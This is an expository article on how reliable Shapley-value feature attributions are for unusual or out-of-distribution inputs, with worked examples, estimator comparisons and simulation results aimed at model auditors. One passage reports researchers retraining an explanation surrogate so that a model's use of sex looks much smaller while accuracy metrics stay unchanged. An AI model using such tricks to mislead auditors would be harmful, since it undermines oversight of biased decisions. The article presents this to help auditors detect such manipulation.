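# How reliable Shapley-value attributions are on out-of-distribution inputs, and what this means for auditing deployed models

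## What a Shapley value says about one prediction, and what counts as an unusual input

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. If a model scores loan applicants on income, age and number of open accounts, the attributions divide one applicant's score among those three features. The Shapley value is one rule for dividing the score. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to share their joint earnings. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to models, most influentially in SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

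The rule suits auditors because they can apply it by running the model, without seeing its inner workings. An attribution-based audit draws conclusions about a model's behaviour from its attributions. For example, an auditor might check the attributions for rejected applicants for heavy weight on a feature that should not matter. But the calculation depends on how the features vary together. The training data give the least information about this for inputs unlike the training data, which may well be the ones the auditor wants explained.

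### The formula

Suppose a model $f$ takes $M$ features, and $x^*$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features that the calculation treats as known, leaving the rest unknown. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,:\,j\notin S} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{M\binom{M-1}{|S|}}$$

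Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out $j$, including the empty one. The square bracket is the change in the expected output when $j$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. In the weight $w(S)$, the binomial coefficient $\binom{M-1}{|S|}$ counts the coalitions of the same size as $S$ that leave out $j$. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, $w(S)$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. For three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*).

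With every feature known, $v$ is simply the prediction $f(x^*)$. With none known, it is the average prediction, $\phi_0$. The attributions always add up to the difference:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j=f(x^*)-\phi_0$$

Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from an average, so they depend on the records used to compute that average, which are called the background data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mortality model with older men as the background. The attributions then explain why one older man's predicted risk differs from the average for older men, rather than from the average for everyone.

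Shapley proved that no other rule has this adding-up property together with three more: equal contributors get equal shares, a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares. The proof, often cited in favour of Shapley-value explanations, assumes a given $v$, but a model does not come with one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list published methods that build $v$ differently and get very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

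### What to put in place of an unknown feature

Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so something has to stand in for the unknown features. Two choices dominate. The conditional value function averages over the values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x^*_S\right]$$

The marginal value function draws the unknown features, written $\bar S$, from the background data without regard to the known ones:

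$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Suppose we know a person's weight but not their body mass index (BMI). The conditional version considers only BMI values that are plausible for that weight. The marginal version pairs the weight with the BMI of anyone in the background data, even if the combination is implausible. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" because it in effect sets some of the model's inputs by hand while the others vary as before.

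According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the conditional version requires a further model of how the features relate, while the marginal version feeds the original model inputs from outside the data distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that variants that stay within realistic data need generative models or assumptions that are often impractical at the speed production systems require. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the conditional and marginal value functions agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are. An auditor who inherits attributions from a live system should therefore find out which definition produced them.

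### Two correlated features, worked through

Take a model that adds two features, $f=x_1+x_2$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), and their correlation is 0.8, so a record with a high $x_1$ usually has a high $x_2$. The average prediction is zero.

For features like these, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the known value. Once $x_1$ is known, the best guess for $x_2$ is $0.8x_1$, and the expected prediction is $x_1+0.8x_1$. The conditional value function is therefore

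$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1.8x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=1.8x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1+x_2$$

Two features can come in only two orders, each with weight one half, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1.8x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1+x_2-1.8x_2)=x_1+0.4(x_1-x_2)$$

In the marginal calculation, fixing either feature leaves the other's average at zero, so $v(\{1\})=x_1$ and $v(\{2\})=x_2$, and the first feature gets exactly $x_1$ in both orders. More generally, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) states that in a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

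At the input (2, 2), both definitions give the first feature an attribution of 2, but they calculate it differently. Under the conditional definition, $x_1$ contributes 3.6 if it is added first, because $x_1=2$ also raises the expected $x_2$ to 1.6. It contributes only 0.4 if it is added second, because $x_2=2$ has already raised the expected prediction to 3.6 and the final prediction is 4. The average of these two contributions is 2.

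At (2, −2), the conditional attribution of $x_1$ is 3.6 and the marginal one is still 2. If $x_1$ comes first, it again raises the expectation to 3.6. If it comes second, $x_2=-2$ has already lowered the expectation to −3.6, and $x_1$ raises it to the actual prediction of zero. The change is 3.6 in both orders. The conditional attribution of $x_2$ is −3.6 and the marginal one is −2, so both sets of attributions sum to zero, as they must, and both would pass a check of the sum.

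The two definitions differ by $0.4(x_1-x_2)$. The correlation leads us to expect similar values for the two features, and the difference is zero when they are equal. It grows as the values move further apart. The difference of 1.6 here comes from the definitions and not from estimation error, because the model and the distribution are fully known.

### Estimating the conditional version

In practice, the data distribution is unknown. The marginal version is still easy to estimate by pasting the known values into rows of background data, running the model on each row and averaging the outputs. For the conditional version, the obvious method is to average the predictions over training records that match the known features exactly, but this quickly fails because exact matches are rare. As Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, hardly anybody is exactly 5.879 feet tall. The average may therefore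 include only the record being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a record is unique, the only match for any non-empty coalition is the record itself, so all the features get equal attributions whatever the model does. In the example above, exact matching at (2, −2) would return 0 and 0 instead of the correct 3.6 and −3.6.

Workable methods follow one of two strategies, described in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023).

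One strategy is to sample the unknown features. For each coalition, the method generates many plausible completions of the record, runs the model on each and averages the results. The completions can come from training records that resemble the known part of the input, from a fitted distribution such as the multivariate normal, or from a generative model. Aas and colleagues, for instance, weight each training record by how close it is to the explained record on the known features. In the example, with $x_1=2$ known, a sampler would draw $x_2$ from a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, and the average of $2+x_2$ would approach 3.6.

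The other strategy is to regress the prediction on the known features. A conditional expectation minimises expected squared error, so any regression fitted with that criterion estimates $v(S)$ directly. Here a regression of $x_1+x_2$ on $x_1$ alone would find a slope of 1.8, and again 3.6 at $x_1=2$. This strategy needs one regression per coalition, or 254 for eight features (the empty and full coalitions need none). Alternatively, a single surrogate model can be trained to handle any set of missing features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces the computation needed for separate regressions by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table without retraining.

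Sampling and regression both depend on having seen records that resemble the known part of the input. The two-feature example has plenty of these, because the calculation conditions only on $x_1=2$ or $x_2=-2$ alone, never on the unusual pair (2, −2). With a third feature, one coalition would require the typical $x_3$ among records with both $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-2$, and there would be almost no such records. The estimator would still return a number, but it would depend on the estimator's assumptions about the shape of the data.

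### Kinds of unusual input

*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) reviews the ways a record can fail to fit a dataset. Two of the basic ones matter here. The first is an extreme value, such as a height of 246 cm, which is unusual on its own. The second is a rare combination of ordinary values, such as a ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall. Checking one column at a time would miss this record, because many people are ten and many are 180 cm tall.

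An input can also lie outside the training data entirely, which *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) defines as lying where the density of the training data is zero. Such inputs can fall in holes within the data as well as beyond its edges. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collection of cat and dog pictures that lacks certain breeds. Whether an input counts as out of distribution also depends on the method used to decide. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes two methods. The first draws the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points, and counts everything beyond it as out of distribution. The second estimates how densely the training points lie around the new one. An input in a hole in the middle of the data is inside the distribution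 by the first method but in a sparse or empty region by the second.

These kinds overlap, since the 246 cm man is probably also taller than anyone in the training data. Two broader terms are useful for audits. An atypical input lies in a sparsely populated part of the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces.

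The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) show why a rare combination is easy to miss. Both lie 2.83 from the centre by plain distance. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for how the features vary together. With $\mu$ for the means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, its square is

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)=\frac{x_1^2-1.6\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{0.36}$$

where the last expression is for the two-feature example. If the data are normal, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* uses this to express unusualness as the share of a population more unusual than a given case, for example a patient with a certain profile of test results. For two features that share is $e^{-D^2/2}$. The point (5, 5) is added for comparison.

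| Input | Conditional attribution of $x_1$ | Marginal attribution of $x_1$ | Plain distance | $D^2$ | Share of records more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.4 | 11% |
| (2, −2) | 3.6 | 2 | 2.83 | 40 | 2 in a billion |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 27.8 | 1 in a million |

So (2, −2) is out of distribution for practical purposes, while (2, 2) is only mildly atypical, even though about one record in 22 has an $x_1$ at least that far from zero. By plain distance, (5, 5) is by far the most unusual of the three points, but by Mahalanobis distance (2, −2) is more unusual. The two definitions agree at (5, 5), even though such an input is extremely rare. They disagree at (2, −2) because it breaks the correlation between the features.

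The Mahalanobis distance relies on estimated means and covariances, which are unreliable when there are few records. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, with 302 training samples and 96 features, had to stabilise the covariance matrix by shrinking it towards a simpler one. It set its alarm threshold from the training data because the chi-squared threshold was only approximate. The distance can also miss unusual inputs when the data form two separate clusters, since a point in the empty space between them can sit at the overall mean and have a distance of zero.

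The explanation method can also create unusual inputs. To explain the ordinary input (2, 2), the marginal version pairs $x_1=2$ with values of $x_2$ from the background data, where −1 is common. But only about one record in 90,000 is more unusual than the pair (2, −1). A combination that does not occur in real data is called an off-manifold point. Such points do no harm when the model is a sum, but a flexible model has had no training there, so its output could be almost anything.

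### What "reliable" can mean

An attribution can be reliable in the sense that it is close to the true Shapley value under the same definition. The difference between the two is the estimation error. Researchers can't measure this error on ordinary data because they don't know the true conditional expectations, so the evidence comes from simulations in which they chose the distribution. In one such simulation, Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, found that the errors grow towards the outer region of the training data.

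An attribution may instead be reliable in the sense of being "true to the model", a phrase from Chen, Janizek and colleagues. They consider an applicant who has been refused a bank loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their means one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This result is nearly guaranteed because, as they explain, the marginal value for a linear model is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean. Still, it clarifies what "true to the model" means. In the two-feature example, 3.6 is an accurate conditional attribution, but a user who reset $x_1$ from 2 to its mean would see the output move by 2.

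Or it may be useful to an auditor, which neither of the other properties guarantees. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tests with people whether the scores researchers use to benchmark explanations match how useful the explanations are to human users.

A small example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how much these can differ. The model returns $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. In nearly all the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. In one very rare record, both features are 5 and the prediction is 25. Since $x=5$ occurs only together with $y=5$, the prediction can be inferred from either value alone. The conditional definition therefore splits the excess of 22.5 over the average equally, giving 11.25 to $y$ and 11.25 to $x$, which the model never uses. These numbers contain no estimation error, but an auditor checking that $x$ plays no part in the decision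 would read them as a violation. Researchers dispute which definition is better in general, and an auditor with a different task might want this behaviour. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider it potentially desirable for detecting a model that relies on a protected class through features correlated with it.

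## One extreme record among a hundred: how thin data distorts an explanation

In the last example, the attributions were correct under the conditional definition, but the definition itself was the problem. Estimation error alone can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two features and a hundred records in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*.

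The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_2$, so its output doesn't depend on $x_1$. The two features are independent standard normal variables. One of the 100 records is (5, 1). Its $x_1$ is far larger than in any other record, since fewer than one normal draw in a million lies that far from zero. The model predicts 10 for this record, and that 10 must be divided between the two features.

Because the features are independent, learning $x_1$ does not change what we should expect of $x_2$. The true share of $x_1$ is therefore 0, and $x_2$ gets all 10. The formula that Aas and colleagues derive for a linear model with independent features (coefficient times distance from the mean) gives the same answer. Exact matching does not:

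| Known | Matching records | Estimated expected prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all 100 | about 0 | 0 |
| $x_1=5$ | only (5, 1) itself | 10 | 0 |
| $x_2=1$ | (5, 1) and any others with $x_2=1$ | 10 | 10 |
| both | only (5, 1) itself | 10 | 10 |

$$\hat\phi_1=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5,\qquad \hat\phi_2=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5$$

The irrelevant feature gets half the prediction, although only one of the four estimates is wrong. The estimate for $x_1=5$ alone is 10 too high, and half of that error reaches the attribution because $x_1$ comes first in half of the orders.

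If the other three estimates are right, the attribution of $x_1$ is half of $\hat v(\{1\})$, the estimated expected prediction when only $x_1=5$ is known. This makes it easy to compare other methods on the same record.

### When the record is new

The outlier here is one of the 100 background records. An applicant whom a deployed model has just scored usually is not. Exact matching computes

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[x^i_S=x^*_S]\,f(x^i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[x^i_S=x^*_S]}$$

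where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a record $x^i$ that matches and 0 otherwise. If (5, 1) is new, no record has $x_1=5$. The formula gives zero divided by zero, and the estimate is undefined. The same happens for $x_2=1$ if no other record has exactly that value.

Software has to fill the gap with some value. It could count the new record as its own match, which gives 5 and 5, as above. Or it could use the overall average of 0 for both single-feature coalitions. Each feature then contributes 0 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, which again averages to 5 for each.

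Sundararajan and Najmi had already argued that exact matching breaks down whenever data are sparse, with or without an outlier. Adding a feature to a coalition can only remove matching records. They fitted a linear model that used three of the ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients, and exact matching gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well. They note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would make every value unique and all ten attributions identical.

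The obvious fix is to accept near matches, for example by counting two values as equal if they lie within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. Researchers who tried both settings got different attributions and found no principle for choosing between them. Near matches also become rare as more features have to match. If the features were independent and normal, a window of 0.1 standard deviations either side of the mean would hold about 8% of records, which is 35 of the 442 patients for one feature, about 3 for two features and usually none for three. At $x_1=5$ neither window would contain a second record even for one feature, since the next-largest value among 100 normal draws is typically around 2.5.

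### Other estimators on the same record

A kernel method weights every record by its closeness to the known value, commonly with the formula $e^{-(x_1^i-5)^2/2h^2}$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. With a narrow bandwidth of 0.5, the outlier has weight 1 and the other 99 records have a combined weight of about 0.002, so the estimate of $v(\{1\})$ is still 10 and $x_1$ still gets 5. With a wide bandwidth of 2, the combined weight of the others rises to about 7. If their values of $x_2$ average out to zero, the estimate falls to 1.2 and $x_1$ gets only 0.6.

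If the record is new, the narrow kernel does at least return a number, but it puts nearly all the weight on the nearest record, whose $x_1$ is around 2.5. The attribution of $x_1$ is then five times whatever $x_2$ that record has, so it could easily be 4 or −4.

The wide kernel does well here only because the features are independent. If their correlation were 0.8, $x_1=5$ would make 4 the best guess for $x_2$, the true $v(\{1\})$ would be 40, and the true attributions would be 20 for $x_1$ and −10 for $x_2$. A kernel with bandwidth 2 would rely mostly on the far more numerous records with $x_1$ around 1, so it would estimate $v(\{1\})$ at about 8 and give $x_1$ an attribution of about 4 instead of 20.

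**A Gaussian model.** Another approach is to fit a multivariate normal distribution and calculate the conditional expectation from it. In the original example this is the correct family. Take the means and variances as known, and let $r$ be the estimated correlation. The estimate is $\hat v(\{1\})=10\,r\,x_1$, so

$$\hat\phi_1=5\,r\,x_1$$

The true correlation is zero, but with 100 records the standard error of $r$ is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 would be unremarkable. With that estimate, the irrelevant feature gets an attribution of 0.5 at $x_1=1$ and 2.5 at $x_1=5$, a quarter of the prediction. The assumed distribution is correct and the sample is ordinary, but the error is five times as large because the record is five times as far out.

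With 10,000 records, the standard error would fall to 0.01 and the typical error at $x_1=5$ to 0.25. But more data would not help if the assumed family of distributions were wrong. When Olsen and Christensen replaced the Gaussian data in a simulation with data from a Burr distribution, the parametric methods became notably less accurate.

**Linear regression.** Regressing the prediction on $x_1$ gives much the same result as the Gaussian model, because the fitted line continues beyond the last data point at the same slope. With $r=0.1$, the attribution of $x_1$ would be 25 at $x_1=50$. The outlier (5, 1) also tilts the line, and would give $x_1$ an attribution of about 1 even if the other 99 records showed no correlation.

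A regression tree divides the range of $x_1$ into intervals and predicts the average within each, so its prediction is constant beyond the last split. If the last interval holds five records, the average of $10x_2$ over those five has a standard error of about 4.5. The attribution of $x_1$ is then typically off by about 2, whether $x_1$ is 5 or 500. But the tree also cannot capture any real trend beyond that split. With a correlation of 0.8, the five largest values of $x_1$ among 100 would average about 2, and the tree would estimate $v(\{1\})$ at around 16 instead of 40 at $x_1 = 5$.

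The original version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for explaining tree-based models, has a related problem because it uses the splits of the model it is explaining to decide which records count as similar. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model has a single split at $x_1=10$, so TreeSHAP estimates the expected prediction at $x_1=8$ by averaging over all records with $x_1$ below 10. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues point out in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) that this version estimates the Shapley values of a game that depends on the tree's structure, rather than conditional or marginal Shapley values.

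A neural network surrogate, trained to predict the model's output from any subset of features, can reproduce the faults of exact matching. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible squared error on the background records is equivalent to exact matching. A sufficiently flexible network therefore approaches exact matching unless something such as strong regularisation prevents this.

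Their example has three independent features and the model $f=10x_1-10x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. The record is (3, −3, 10), and the prediction is 60. The values 3 and −3 are rare but not extreme, so when only one of them is known, a reasonable estimator correctly gives an expected prediction of 30. When only $x_3=10$ is known, the estimator has no data to use except the record itself, so it returns about 60. If it also returns 60 for every pair, the Shapley formula gives 30 to $x_3$ and 15 to each of the other two features. The true shares are 0 for $x_3$ and 30 for each of the others. Exact matching would have given 20 to each feature, so an estimator that is accurate for moderately rare values but not for extreme ones can produce worse attributions than one that is inaccurate for both.

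In their simulation, the irrelevant feature, $x_3$, still had higher importance than the average of the other two when a kernel-based surrogate had 100,000 records. When they sampled from a smoothed version of the data instead, its importance fell to near zero above 10,000 records. It isn't obvious why, because with the smoothing they describe, the outlier should still carry almost all the weight at $x_3=10$, even among 100,000 records.

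An auditor would get little warning of any of this from the output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which concerns importance averaged over a population, reports that work on the conditional version has dealt almost entirely with point estimates. It also notes that shapr, a software package with many conditional estimators, provides no confidence intervals with established coverage for its importance estimates.

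### Too little data or the wrong assumptions

Zhao and colleagues divide the error of an attribution into two parts. Write $\hat\phi_N$ for the estimate from $N$ records, $\hat\phi_\infty$ for what the same method would return with unlimited data, and $\phi$ for the true value. Then

$$\hat\phi_N-\phi=\underbrace{(\hat\phi_N-\hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty-\phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

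Observation bias comes from having too few records, and structural bias comes from assumptions that don't fit the data. Observation bias is not a bias in the usual statistical sense, since it varies from sample to sample. The 2.5 from the Gaussian model is all observation bias, because the model has the right form and the value would converge to zero with more records.

They classify the 5 from exact matching as observation bias too, because exact matching converges to the truth as data accumulate. But if $x_1$ is continuous, no second record will ever have exactly the same value. If $x_1$ is recorded to one decimal place, matches do turn up, but only about one record in 7 million would have $x_1=5.0$.

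The table lists the attributions for $x_1$ at (5, 1), with that record among the 100. It also shows what the same methods would return if the correlation were 0.8.

| Method | Independent features | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 20 |
| Exact matching | 5 | 5 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 2 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Assume independence | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, correlation one standard error too high | 2.5 | 20.9 |

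Widening the kernel averages over more records, which reduces observation bias. But the added records are less similar to the one being explained, which raises structural bias if the features are related. Assuming independence is the limiting case, and it is perfect in the first column and worst in the second. The Gaussian model does reasonably well in both because it has the right form, but an analyst with real data can't be sure of that. Checking the form here would take more records near $x_1=5$, where there is only one.

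### Tests on bike rentals and incomes

Zhao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in two public datasets. Bike Sharing has about 17,000 hourly counts of bicycle rentals. Census Income has records for 48,842 adults, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. They explained tree-based models using a surrogate that estimates the conditional version, TreeSHAP, and four methods that fill in the unknown features regardless of the known ones.

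To measure observation bias, they compared attributions computed from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records with attributions from the full training set. The methods that ignore the known features stabilized by 1,000 records at the latest. The surrogate was much more sensitive to sample size, and on the Census data its error was still much larger than the others' at 10,000 records. The comparison probably understates the surrogate's error, because it counts any error that remains with the full training set of 15,379 or 32,561 records as zero.

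Another of their tests avoids this problem because the right answer is known. They added a column of random noise to each dataset. Each value came from a normal distribution around 0 with probability 0.999, and otherwise from one around 10. Only about 15 records in the Bike Sharing training set and 33 in the Census one had noise around 10. They trained the surrogate on all the data and explained 100 predictions for each kind of noise. The noise should have received no credit, but on both datasets the surrogate gave it high importance in the records where it was around 10. The same error appeared in the (5, 1) example, and this training set is more than a hundred times larger, so a large dataset doesn't prevent the error when few records resemble the one being explained.

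The other methods had structural bias instead. The Census data included working time twice, in hours per week and in minutes per week. Under the conditional definition, the two features must get equal attributions because each determines the other. TreeSHAP and the four methods that ignore the known features gave attribution only to hours. The surrogate gave some to both, though not equally. Giving none to minutes is an error only if the goal is to estimate the conditional version.

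Checking a surrogate's overall accuracy may not reveal its weakness on rare records. With real data, Olsen and Christensen judge conditional estimators by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated value for each coalition, averaged over coalitions and test records. Rare records hardly affect this average. Yeh and colleagues exploited this by taking a model that used a person's sex to predict income and retraining its surrogate to behave differently only on unrealistic inputs. The importance attributed to sex fell by more than half, while the surrogate's average squared error on validation data went from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

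### Where there is no correct value to estimate

In the (5, 1) example, the expected prediction given $x_1=5$ is well defined because a normal distribution has some density everywhere. If $x_1$ were instead uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, the model would still return 10 for (5, 1), but the expected prediction given $x_1=5$ would be undefined.

A conditional expectation is a function $g(x_1)$ whose average over the records in any range of $x_1$ equals the average prediction for those records. The function that is 0 everywhere meets this definition, and so does one that is 0 up to 3 and equals $10(x_1-3)$ beyond it. Because no record ever lies above 3, the two have the same averages and the same squared error on every possible dataset. The first gives $v(\{1\})=0$, which attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 10 to $x_2$, while the second gives $v(\{1\})=20$, which attributes 10 to $x_1$ and 0 to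 $x_2$. Other choices of $g$ would produce any other split.

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues state the general result that conditional Shapley values are well defined, with probability one, for an input drawn from the data distribution. The result does not guarantee this for an input that the distribution cannot produce.

If we require $g$ to be continuous, the many records just either side of $x_1=1$ fix its value there, but nothing lies close to $x_1=5$ to fix it there. Both exact values have probability zero, as any exact value of a continuous feature does, so the two points differ only in how much data lies nearby. If the features are independent at 5 as well, the answer there is 0. But the data show independence only between −3 and 3, so extending it to 5 is an assumption, which may be a good one if the analyst knows how the features arise.

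Choosing between the two functions requires either records from the missing region or an assumption. More computation won't help, and neither will more records from the same source. *Engression* (2023), which proposes a regression method for such regions, measures extrapolation uncertainty by how far two models can differ beyond the range of the training data. The two functions above differ by 20 at $x_1=5$ and by 470 at $x_1=50$. The paper shows that ordinary regression can have arbitrarily large errors beyond that range. Its method can extrapolate, but it needs an assumption about how noise enters the relationship, and if the assumption fails, the method falls back on a straight line.

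How much of an explanation is affected depends on what is unusual about the input. With ten features, 1,022 coalitions need estimating. If one feature has an impossible value, the conditional values of the 511 coalitions that contain it are undefined. If two ordinary values never occur together, the same is true of the 255 coalitions that contain both. With only two features, as in the earlier example at (2, −2), no coalition that needs estimating contains both, so the conditional attributions are well defined even if the input itself is impossible. Marginal attributions are always defined, because the model returns an output for any combination of values.

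## A simulation with known answers: error measured input by input

The examples so far show that conditional attributions can be wrong for a single badly placed record, but not how the error varies across an ordinary set of inputs, from the middle of the data to the edge. Measuring that requires the true conditional attributions for many records, which are available only in simulated data. Olsen published a study of this kind in December 2023.

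### The set-up

Olsen drew 1,000 training records and 250 test records from the same eight-dimensional normal distribution. Every feature has mean zero and standard deviation one. Neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, features two places apart 0.25, and so on, halving at each step. The response is

$$y=1+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j\cos(x_j)+0.8\,g(x_1,x_2)-g(x_3,x_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad g(a,b)=ab+ab^2+a^2b$$

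where the $\beta_j$ lie between −0.8 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The model to explain is a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature and, here, a smooth surface for each of the two interacting pairs.

Because the joint distribution of the features is known, so is the distribution of the features outside a coalition given those inside it. For each of the 254 coalitions, a researcher can draw thousands of completions from this exact conditional distribution and average the model's outputs. With enough draws, this gives the true attributions to any desired precision. These are the true attributions for the fitted model, so if the model predicts badly at the edge of the data, that does not count as attribution error.

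The error measure is the mean absolute error (MAE). For one record $x$ it is

$$\text{MAE}(x)=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}\bigl|\hat\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x)\bigr|$$

Most comparisons of estimators then average this error over all the test records. An average of 0.3 could mean an error of 0.3 on every record, or 0.1 on 240 records and 5.1 on the other ten. The difference would matter to an auditor who has to explain one of those ten. Olsen's contribution was to look at the records separately.

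### The same records were hard for every method

The comparison covered every kind of sampler and regression described earlier, along with the method that ignores dependence between features. The methods that could represent a normal distribution had the lowest average error. Most methods had outliers, meaning test records with an error more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Plots of the methods' errors against each other showed that the same test records had large errors under every method.

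Olsen then coloured each record by its straight-line distance from the mean of the training data. The records furthest from the mean had the largest errors. Methods that assumed the right family of distributions had smaller errors than the more flexible methods, but their errors also grew with distance. Olsen attributes this to the estimators having little or no data far from the mean to learn how the features depend on each other.

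So an auditor probably can't fix an inaccurate explanation of a remote record by switching estimators. It is less clear whether comparing two estimators would reveal the problem. The MAE discards the sign of each error, so it doesn't show whether the methods erred in the same direction, which could make two estimators agree on a wrong number.

### Thin data or larger attributions

Errors are also likely to be large far from the centre because attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This total is larger in magnitude for records whose predictions are far from the average, so an estimator that was always wrong by 10% would have its largest absolute errors on those records. Olsen acknowledges this, and the errors did grow as predictions moved further from the average.

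The design makes the effect strong. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ both increase from 1 to 2, the term $0.8\,g(x_1,x_2)$ increases from 2.4 to 16, while the sum of the eight cosine terms always stays between $-5.2$ and $5.2$.

Olsen points out that dividing each error by the distance between the prediction and the average, a natural correction, fails when that distance is near zero. This happens in the earlier two-feature example at (2, −2), where the attributions are 3.6 and −3.6 and the prediction equals the average. Dividing by the total size of the true attributions, here 7.2, would avoid the problem, but Olsen does not report errors scaled this way.

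A rough calculation suggests how much each cause matters. It uses two methods to estimate the expected value of just the term $0.8\,g(x_1,x_2)$ when only $x_1$ is known. The first averages the term over the training records whose $x_1$ lies within 0.25 of the known value. The second assumes a normal distribution, estimates the correlation from the 1,000 records (taking means and variances as known), and averages the term over 250 random completions.

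| | $x_1=1$ | $x_1=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| True expected value | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| Training records within 0.25 | 121 | 2.4 |
| Standard error, averaging nearby records | 0.20 (13%) | 9.5 (44%) |
| Standard error, normal distribution | 0.15 (9%) | 1.5 (7%) |

The percentages are relative to the true value. By that measure, only the method that depends on nearby records does much worse at $x_1=3$, although the absolute error is much larger there for both methods. The normal method's absolute error grows tenfold mainly because the term becomes larger and steeper, so the same uncertainty about $x_2$ has a larger effect. This may be why a correct parametric assumption did not remove Olsen's pattern.

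The calculation also suggests that comparing two methods' errors is a better test than looking at either method alone. Both methods estimate the same attributions for a given record, so the ratio of their errors is free of the size effect. Here the ratio rises from 1.4 to about 6.5. Olsen's plots compare methods record by record, but he does not report how this ratio changes with distance.

Olsen does write that the other experiments in the larger study gave similar results. One of them has only the cosine terms, so its true output stays within a fixed band however extreme the input, and a pattern that persists there is harder to explain by the size of the output. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because a cosine is still much further from its average of about 0.6 when $x$ is near 3 than when $x$ is near 0, and Olsen gives no figures for that experiment. Thin data very likely accounts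 for part of the pattern, especially for the flexible methods, but the study does not establish how much.

### Size and ranking

Olsen is less concerned about auditors who want only a rough ranking of the features, because he found that most methods identified the truly influential ones. He advises more care when the attribution values feed into further analysis, and says the user should then consider where the record lies relative to the training data.

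The evidence for the reassuring part is thin, because it comes from plots of only three test records. He chose them to have predictions below, near and above the average, rather than for their distance from the centre. The evidence also concerns only the top of the ranking. If the true attributions are 10, 4 and 3.5, errors of 1 cannot displace the first feature but can swap the other two. An auditor checking that a feature plays no part in a decision needs to tell 0 from 0.5, and a correct list of the most influential features does not help with that. In the earlier example of (5, 1), exact matching ranked an irrelevant feature joint first.

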